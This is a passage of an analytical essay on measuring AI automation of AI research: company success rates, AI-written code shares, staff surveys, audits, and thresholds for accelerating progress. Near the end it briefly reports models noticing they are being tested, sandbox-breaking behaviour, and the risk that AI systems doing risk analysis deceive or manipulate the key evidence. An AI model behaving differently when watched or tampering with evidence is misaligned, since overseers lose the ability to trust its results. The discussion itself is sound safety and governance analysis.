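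This reasoning works best for a model that researchers have used for months. On a model's first day inside the company, there is no usage to measure, so test results are the main evidence. The reasoning also works less well for a small developer, since a larger rival could get much more research out of the same model.

### Success rates on OpenAI's own tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

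OpenAI had described its method in September, when it published success rates for January to July. An AI system it calls an "agentic classifier" judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The November figures probably come from a similar method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the time bands in the November figures also depend on estimated human effort.

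Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose researchers give agents 1,000 tasks, and the classifier can determine the outcome of 600, of which 276 are successes. The company would report a success rate of 46%, but the true rate would be 28% if all 400 remaining tasks failed and 68% if they all succeeded. The classifier may also count work as finished that a researcher later has to repair. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

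The time bands are less reliable than METR's task lengths, which mostly come from timing people. If the estimates were double the true times, the 46% would apply to tasks of one to two hours. Such an error would affect the trend less if it stayed the same from March to October.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae. This effect can be large because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model). If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both, the combined rate would be 52%. If they shifted to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68%, even if the agents were no better at either. OpenAI could separate changes in the mix of tasks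 from changes in the agents' success at each kind by applying October's success rates to March's mix.

The other rates are just as uneven. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. From August to October, the rates by research phase were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest rates are the most informative for a replacement threshold, because a company still needs its engineers if agents fail at three-quarters of the inference code.

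OpenAI also publishes how much its researchers use agents, which is easier to measure but harder to interpret. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, the median was about $2,400 a day, and the top tenth of researchers by use each used about $23,000 or more. Spending rises when agents do more useful work, but also when they repeat failed attempts or researchers switch to a more expensive model.

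The count of agent-workdays has the same weakness, and readers easily mistake it for output. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran. The October figure uses a different unit: 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, or about 8 per working day if researchers work five days a week. Comparing 3.1 directly with 5.7 therefore understates the growth.

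Some measures of automation do not rise just because agents run longer. OpenAI, for example, found that posts had declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. The decline is reasonable evidence that agents now answer some questions that colleagues used to answer, but it covers only this kind of work.

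### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's index samples the company's work, and Anthropic's own models rate Claude's share of each task from 0 to 5. Claude led 26% of the work (level 4) in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. The index suits a replacement threshold better than a success rate on delegated tasks does, because it also counts work that nobody gives to Claude.

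The index also has a threshold of its own. It counts only the tasks that Claude leads, so it can exaggerate small changes and miss large ones. If every task had been at level 3 in February and 26% had moved up to level 4 by August, the share that Claude leads would have risen from zero to 26%, while the average rating rose by only about a quarter of a level. Claude could also go from helping occasionally to doing large parts of most tasks, and the share it leads would still be zero. Anthropic can avoid both problems by publishing the share of work at each level.

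The most obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own work. A model might take a confident summary of its own work at face value, or fail to notice how much a researcher contributed in conversation. The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because a rater that exaggerated at random would have rated Claude as leading much of the work then too. But mistakes are most likely on tasks close to level 4, and there were probably far fewer of those in February. If 40% of the August tasks were really at level 3 and the rater placed 30% of them one level too high, those errors would account for 12 of the 26 percentage points.

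People who don't know the model's ratings could rate a random sample of the same tasks, which would show how large this error is. Outsiders have little evidence until then. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's.

### Counting AI-written code

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In April 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that well over 30% of the code the company checked in involved people accepting AI suggestions. The figures are a year apart and may count different kinds of help. An engineer who accepts a suggestion for the end of a line gets much less help than one who asks an agent to write a whole program.

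Coding is also only part of research. The researcher in the earlier example spends 16 hours of her 40-hour week coding, so if AI did 80% of that work, it would replace about 13 hours, or 32% of her week.

Even 32% may be too high, because the total amount of code is not fixed. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand. It still does, but agents now add 4,000 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would have written before. AI now writes 80% of the team's code but has taken over none of its old work. Agents may also write more lines than a person would to do the same thing.

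The total amount of code produced might be more informative than the share written by AI. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, considers what growth in Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers' productivity. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Then even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. If code output per person grows by much more than that, either AI is also speeding up the other work, or people are producing code they previously wouldn't have thought worth the effort. Code counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

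### One month's work, five published figures

Two hypothetical companies have identical staff, agents and projects, and each has 200 research tasks in a month. Researchers keep 80 and give 120 to agents. The agents complete 48 without help and another 36 after a person corrects them. They fail at 16, and nobody can tell whether the last 20 succeeded. The agents' accepted work includes 24,000 lines of code, and people write 6,000.

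| What the company reports | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success on delegated tasks with a clear outcome | 84 of 100 | 84% |
| Code written by AI | 24,000 of 30,000 lines | 80% |
| Success without help on delegated tasks with a clear outcome | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| All tasks that AI completed, with or without help | 84 of 200 | 42% |
| All tasks that AI completed without help | 48 of 200 | 24% |

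One company could truthfully report 84% and the other 24%. If a threshold required AI to do half the work, the first company would seem far past it and the second less than halfway to it.

Researchers at OpenAI gave tasks to agents, which completed 46% of them without help. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all sampled work, whether people or Claude did it, and includes work in which a person supervised and corrected Claude. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show which company has automated more of its research.

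OpenAI also counted human help differently in its two reports. The September success rates included tasks where a person had intervened, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The November rates excluded such tasks. In the example, that change alone would cut the published rate from 84% to 48%. A developer that tracks a threshold over time should therefore fix the denominator and the permitted help in advance, and publish the count for every row of such a table.

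### Asking the staff

People who work with a model every day may notice strengths and weaknesses that logs don't record. Anthropic has surveyed them to judge whether its models had reached its former threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it surveyed 18 staff members, mostly heavy users of its coding agent. None believed the model could fully automate such a job. For Claude Opus 4.6, it surveyed 16, and none thought the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

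METR (2026) concluded that the survey on Opus 4.6 provides little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the difficulty of getting calibrated answers and had doubts about the sample size, the granularity of the questions and how Anthropic framed them. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with up to about 17% of all staff saying "yes". A company that wants an early warning should ask for the probability of replacement, because a yes-or-no question records the same answer from someone who sees a 1% chance and someone who sees a 40% chance.

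Employees give more varied answers when asked about productivity. The LessWrong user wunan quotes another commentator's summary of an Anthropic system card, according to which heavy users reported a median gain of two times and a mean of over three times. The higher mean implies that a few people reported very large gains. The Indian Express reported that in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came partly from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

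OpenAI used a better kind of question when it asked 101 members of its research organisation what other resources they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is a large gain but far less than 12 times. The 40% figure is also close to the loss of half the staff that Clymer and colleagues use in their test of dependence. But the trade was hypothetical, so nobody had to work with fewer people or less computing power.

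In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024. This closely resembles the comparison that defines OpenAI's High level, so the answers, taken at face value, suggest that the model had reached it. But researchers might prefer the model because it replies at once and never needs managing, even if the engineer would contribute more over several months. A poll meant to test for the High level should ask which of the two would produce more usable research by a stated date.

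### What randomised trials found

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. In a trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

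So a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but developers believed it had taken 80. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their time by the same proportion, a reported doubling of speed would really be an increase of about a third, and a reported 12-fold speedup would still be about 8-fold. Misjudging time is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the Slack polls and more cautious estimates. People may also be thinking only of the tasks where AI helps most, or counting extra work they would not otherwise have done.

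The trial is limited as evidence about AI companies in 2026 because the developers mostly used models from early 2025, and many had little experience with the tools. They also knew their projects so well that AI helped them less. The trial's most durable finding is that workers can feel faster when they are slower, so a company should not rely on their estimates alone.

In February, METR (2026) announced new data from a follow-up covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now finished 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits finished 4% sooner, but both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR thought the real gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

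A trial misses the largest gains if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on a quarter of tasks and by 10% on the rest, and that all the tasks take equally long without AI. The average saving is 22.5%, but a trial that leaves out the first quarter would measure a saving of only 10%.

An AI company could avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning tasks to the newest model or the previous one, since few researchers would refuse to work with the older one. It should choose the tasks from its normal queue before anyone knows which model each will get. This trial would measure what each new model adds rather than how much researchers gain from AI in total, but the company could estimate the total by multiplying the gains from several successive models.

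### What an outside auditor would need to see

Companies produce the success rates, code shares and staff surveys themselves. The closest thing to an audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, who held around fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

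To check a published share of automated work, an auditor would need to see more than the spreadsheet behind it:

| What the auditor sees | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| All the work records, including tasks that nobody gave to AI | Whether the company left out work that AI does badly |
| The rater's instructions, plus a random sample of tasks to rate again | Whether an AI rater is too generous |
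| Every excluded task, with the reason | Whether the company dropped failures as "uncertain" |
| Logs of human corrections, including those after delivery | Whether work "without help" really had none |
| Old and new methods applied to the same month | Whether a rise comes from the method |
| The date on which staff began using each unreleased model | Whether the figure covers the strongest model in use |
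| Private interviews with researchers whom the auditor chooses | Whether the records match how people work |

This check is manageable. If an auditor drew 400 tasks at random and found that AI led 26% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. If two people each spent half an hour on every task, the check would take 400 hours, or ten person-weeks. METR spent about 28 person-weeks at Anthropic. It is harder to find people who understand the company's research well enough to tell a substantial correction from a trivial one but have no stake in the result.

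An auditor also needs to compare what the company publishes with what it believes privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version alone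 had much less reason to suspect.

Giving an auditor access does not by itself let the public check the auditor's work. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that this makes the findings harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold which research methods are working, but a much weaker one for withholding how many tasks a company excluded from its figures or how often people had to step in, since a competitor could do little with those numbers.

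An audit agreement could list in advance the counts that the company must publish, and allow it to redact only other material. The agreement should also let the auditor disclose when the company has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material, as METR was allowed to do at Anthropic.

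## Judging whether automation has sped up AI progress

An acceleration threshold depends on how fast models are improving. A company may not know whether that pace has increased, even if it has audited figures for how much of its research AI does. To judge this, someone has to estimate how much extra research gets done in the time AI saves, how much that research improves the models, and how much of the improvement would have happened without AI.

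### From saved hours to extra research

By Amdahl's law, AI that does 80% of a project ten times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and the overall speed-up can't exceed five however fast the AI gets. Once AI is fast, automating more of the work helps more than speeding up the part already automated. Doing the same 80% a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only to 4.8, which is less than the 5.3 gained by doing 90% of the work ten times faster.

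Amdahl's law assumes that every project consists of the same tasks and that they happen one after another. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| How the people's 20% relates to the AI's 80% | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| It comes before or after the AI's part | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| People do it while the AI works | 5 times | 5 times |
| Extra AI work can partly make up for less of it | 6.3 times | 40 times |
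| Only the people who already do it can do it | No gain | No gain |

The third row describes a team that runs many more experiments instead of choosing a few carefully. Its figures come from the economists' formula for combining tasks, with a weight of 0.8 on the AI's part (10^0.8 = 6.3), and they have no upper limit. A team of ten illustrates the last row. Eight people do the engineering and two decide what to run. If AI takes over the engineering but the engineers can't decide what to run, the team finishes no more projects than before. If all eight could decide as well as the other two, the team would finish five times as many.

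Counting discoveries is no more reliable than counting hours. Many people say that agents can contribute to research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If 60 of an orchard's 100 apples hang low and take a quarter of the picking time, a robot that picks all 60 instantly makes the harvest only a third faster. Similarly, a company could credit AI with most of its improvements even though AI saved little of the effort.

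METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, and that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, mostly because they spent so long on ideas that didn't work. METR then had six AI models try to improve the March 2026 version of the code, which people had already optimised heavily. Agents have made only small contributions so far. But the easiest improvements had already been made, so the test doesn't show how much agents would have helped with the first ones.

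### From extra research to better models

Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats research effort as a combination of people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI agents. It cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people also have a weight of a third in research effort, doubling everyone's productivity raises effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls would raise effort by a factor of only 2.3. The true figure would probably be lower, because computing power limits research more as everything else speeds up.

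Some experiments also take a long time to run. If a team spends a week designing an experiment, three weeks running it and a week analysing the results, AI that did the design and analysis instantly would cut the cycle from five weeks to three. The team could run more experiments in parallel, but only if it had enough chips.

Diminishing returns further widen the gap between labour and progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power as a year earlier to train a model to a given level. Research effort also roughly tripled each year. On those figures, developers had to keep tripling their effort to maintain the pace. A single doubling of effort would speed up progress at first, but the speed-up would fade as the remaining improvements became harder to find, leaving the company about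 seven and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. To double the pace permanently, research effort would have to grow ninefold every year.

Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain per year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would make that 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) in a year, which is three times their normal rate of progress.

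### How strong the feedback is

Better models do some of the research behind the next ones, and the main dispute is how strong this feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, but diminishing returns mean the next doubling takes about twice as much research effort. For acceleration to sustain itself without extra people or chips, the better model has to supply that effort, so each point must make research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers reported, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.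 At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about half, when it would need to double. The figure has been rising, though, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam reached a much lower estimate. He calculated that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% is only about a 1.7-fold increase.

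Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Let *f* be its strength as a share of the strength it needs. If extra staff and chips produce one unit of progress, the resulting models add *f* units, the next ones add *f*², and so on. The total is

1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1 / (1 − *f*)

as long as *f* is below 1 and stays constant.

| Case | Feedback strength *f* | Pace compared with no feedback |
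|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| Progress at double the pace | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1 or more | Keeps rising |

In this simple model, a company would cross a doubling threshold at half the strength needed for a runaway acceleration. Doubling is therefore a reasonable point for a warning, but poor evidence that a runaway has begun.

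All of these estimates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of algorithmic progress of three times a year, based on the first stage of training. They also list an estimate of ten times a year for the whole development process. Substituting that figure alone would double *f* to about 1.2, which is above the line, though the other inputs might then need to change too. Two of the researchers, in a research note for METR (2026), described the calibration as a very loose first draft. They thought the most uncertain link was how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

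Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the sceptics' reasons. Naam argued that OpenAI's own data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns would make each gain in capability add less speed, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last.

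METR's November assessment of Anthropic contradicted Naam's last point for at least one company. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further gains within 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it was not confident. In the simple model above, a 1.9-fold pace implies an *f* of about 0.47, or about 0.4 if AI caused four-fifths of the increase in pace. Both values are at least double Naam's estimate but well short of 1, so they don't refute his argument from diminishing returns.

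Others expect the acceleration to compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If the pace has doubled, the next year's worth of progress at the old rate takes six months. If that progress doubles the pace again, the following year's worth takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and so on, with the total never exceeding a year. But this calculation assumes that *f* has already passed 1 and stays above it.

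According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models improved very suddenly, because both reward persistence and offer many easy gains. If so, models might improve suddenly at AI research too. The analogy is strongest for problems where a program can check the answer. It is weaker for deciding which architecture to build, since nobody knows whether the choice was good until after an expensive training run.

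An acceleration could also be real but brief. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect AI to cause some, because it will help with certain parts of training more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a company's computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.8 times, and further improvements to that process can't raise it more than twofold in total. Some improvements are also limited by hardware. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A company might therefore cross an acceleration threshold and be back at its old pace a year later.

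### Choosing an index, a baseline and a period

To detect a change of pace, a developer needs a measure that normally rises steadily. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, the ninefold annual gain in Anthropic's example equals about 14 points and the 81-fold gain about 29. A developer could therefore define a threshold as "29 points in a year" instead of "double the rate of progress", and outsiders could check it, at least for released models.

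The time needed to detect a change in pace depends on the size of the change and on how precisely the index scores each model. The table assumes that the old trend is exactly 14.5 points a year, that the pace changes suddenly, and that one new model appears every two months. A change counts as detected once the new slope exceeds the old one by twice the new slope's margin for random error.

| Typical error in one score | Change in pace | Time until it shows | Progress by then, in months at the old pace |
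|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 times | 6 months (4 models) | 12 |
| 2 points | 5 times | 2 months (2 models) | 10 |
| 4 points | 2 times | 10 months (6 models) | 20 |
| 4 points | 5 times | 4 months (3 models) | 20 |

A fivefold change can be detected much sooner, but the models have improved about as much by then. To catch the change earlier, a developer needs more frequent measurements or a more precise index. It can measure more often by scoring unfinished and unreleased models.

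In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, especially on long practical tasks, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused the jump. By November, METR had a year of data, including data on models that Anthropic had not released. According to Infobae, the unreleased models account for the difference between METR's estimate of 1.9 times and the 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

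Even then, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. There is little doubt that scores were rising faster, but the pace may or may not have doubled. METR added that it would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, because the interval covers only statistical error. A threshold defined as a doubling of the pace should state whether the central estimate, the upper end or the lower end of the interval has to reach two. The upper end is better for a warning, because a developer that waits for the lower end will probably act months late.

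The estimate depends as much on the baseline as on the new data. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the baseline, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6. The baseline could also be too high, because Anthropic's threshold calls for one without significant AI contributions, and researchers were already using coding assistants in 2025. If AI had raised the baseline by 10%, the true acceleration would be about 2.1 times.

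Anthropic requires the baseline to cover at least three model generations, which reduces the chance that one weak or strong release distorts it. But the policy gives no dates, and each year of AI-assisted research makes it harder to remember how fast progress was without AI. If a developer updated its baseline every year, the rate of progress could double, become the new baseline, and have to double again before the threshold applied. The policy should give the baseline as a number, with the dates and models used to calculate it.

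The choice of index can introduce an error that more data won't remove. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, which are easy to check, and Infobae notes that METR thought this could exaggerate the real improvement. Cunningham and colleagues formalise this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones, and that would still be serious for an AI research threshold because the narrow capabilities are the ones that feed back into research. But a developer should report results on open-ended work separately, since much of the harm in its threat model depends on abilities beyond optimising code.

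### When AI only keeps progress on trend

A developer that finds progress has sped up must also work out why. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. Anthropic's threshold allows for this uncertainty by requiring only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

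Deciding what to do is harder when progress has not sped up at all. Suppose an index has risen by 14 points a year for several years. Then ideas become harder to find and new chips arrive late, so that progress without AI would fall to 7 points a year. If AI doubles that pace, the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, and its chart shows a straight line even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

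Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 partly to address this case, and decided that the case would not cross the threshold. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed, and in the example it is no faster. Anthropic excluded the case because it thinks the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. If a slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling the boost from AI, the trend may well continue unchanged. Anthropic also acknowledges that the threshold has proven difficult to put into practice.

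There is a good case for comparing AI progress with its past pace rather than with what would have happened without AI. If capabilities arrive at the usual pace, developers and governments have as much time to prepare for them as before. A company can also check its past pace against records, whereas nobody can observe progress without AI. If a threshold relied only on that second comparison, the company could argue for almost any answer.

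The weakness is that the two effects may stop cancelling out. In the example, progress without AI fell partly because chips were late. If the chips arrive and progress without AI returns to 14 points a year, AI doubles that to 28 almost at once. The company would cross the threshold just as the acceleration began, with no time to prepare. Anthropic's words "observe or expect" help if the company anticipates this, but a company that regards its trend as normal has little reason to look for it.

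A flat trend can also occur at any feedback strength below 1. An *f* of 0.5 doubles progress whether outside inputs are growing quickly or slowly, so a company could move from 0.2 to 0.5 during a chip shortage without the trend changing. By then it might depend heavily on its agents, and a rival or thief with more computing power could use the same models to progress much faster. On balance, Anthropic is right to keep its most demanding measures for progress that has visibly accelerated, but it should add an alert threshold for when AI is keeping the trend from slowing.

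Such an alert needs an estimate of progress without AI, and one way to get it is to calculate how much progress the other inputs should have produced. For example, if a company's research staff grew 1.5 times in a year and its computing power for experiments doubled, and staff has a weight of one-third and computing power two-thirds, then research effort without AI grew by a factor of 1.5^(1/3) × 2^(2/3), or about 1.8. If algorithmic efficiency normally rises in step with effort, it should also have risen about 1.8 times. If it tripled as usual, its growth rate was about 1.8 times what the other inputs can explain (ln 3 / ln 1.8). The difference is an upper estimate of AI's effect, because it also includes luck and anything else the calculation leaves out.

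Experiments could narrow the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be rough, but they would show whether labour or computing power limited progress more, and so how much a company could gain from more AI labour.

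Outsiders can't yet do the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much AI companies spend running agents for research, and little on how much training compute recent models used. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is now 5% or 50% without the starting figure.

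## Deciding that the line has been crossed, and revising it

In November 2026, METR thought Anthropic's pace of progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old level, a range that included Anthropic's threshold of 2 times. Better data might have narrowed the range, but someone still had to decide whether the threshold had been crossed. The answer depended on who had to prove what, who decided, and which version of the threshold applied.

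### How early the alarm has to sound

An alert threshold has to be far enough below the real one to leave time for testing and preparation. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer for this purpose. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. It also records that the company moved from testing every three months to every six, or sooner if the effective scale of training had quadrupled, because the shorter cycle had pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly.

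A fixed buffer runs out sooner as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, the effective scale of training grows ninefold a year, so a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double that pace, it lasts about five months.

A developer can instead work out how early an alert must come by adding up the delays. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The latest report can therefore be seven months out of date by the time the next one appears. If safeguards then take six months to build, the alert has to come 13 months before the threshold is reached. In that time, the effective scale of training grows about 11-fold at the ordinary pace and about 117-fold at double the pace.

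Anthropic shortens the delay by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. With a delay of one month instead of seven, the alert could be set about 4-fold below the threshold at the ordinary pace, or 13-fold below it at double that pace.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, whether a company concludes that a threshold has been crossed depends on its default assumption. It can treat the threshold as crossed until it has ruled that out, or as uncrossed until somebody shows otherwise.

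In October 2024 Anthropic required an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, because tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be overly cautious. Its current wording for automated research instead puts the burden on showing that the threshold has been met. The company considers it met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. For the acceleration condition, the company must observe or expect a doubling, find it plausible that automation explains much of that doubling, and think further acceleration likely. "Plausible" and "likely" are different standards of proof, so two evaluators could agree on every fact and still reach different findings.

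The companies are more cautious about some other dangers than about automated research. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. One of Google's levels applies when it cannot rule out that a model would undermine human control, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies once serious sabotage is plausible. For automated research, all three define their main levels by what a model can do or has done, although Google's alert thresholds are meant to flag that a model may be close to such a level.

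A developer could choose the default by comparing how bad the two mistakes would be. If missing a real crossing would be *L* times as bad as adding safeguards unnecessarily, the developer should add them once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1 / (1 + *L*). If *L* is 20, that is about 5%. A developer that waits until a crossing is more likely than not is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, which is hard to reconcile with a threat model that ends in catastrophe.

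### Weighing evidence that conflicts

A model that can't replace researchers may still speed them up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rated the risk from automated research as low because the model was much less capable than the company's researchers and engineers, and because its contribution to the pace of research was in line with current trends.

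Only the comparison with trends bears on acceleration, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can be in line with current trends even if those trends have sped up. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 had been close to double the earlier pace. A system card should therefore give the dates of the trend it uses.

Some evidence does little to rule out a crossing. wunan quotes a commentator who complained that all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation, and that the card gave very little evidence against imminent dramatic acceleration. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. Suppose a company starts with a 30% probability that it has crossed its threshold, and nobody in a small staff survey thinks it has. If the company would expect that result 50% of the time after a crossing and 95% of the time otherwise, the probability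 falls to 18%. If an index of capability then rises unusually fast, which is three times as likely after a crossing as without one, the probability rises to 40%. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would still report no crossing, while one that acts at a 5% probability would have acted from the start.

Test results are also less convincing if models can tell they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the model's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

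Automation can undermine the evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that once a company crosses the research threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be good at deception. It therefore asks for very high standards of evidence at that point, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. A developer should apply these standards before crossing the threshold, since Anthropic's models already rate how much of its research AI leads. The developer could keep one set of measurements, even a small one, that people collect and analyse without AI.

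### Who decides

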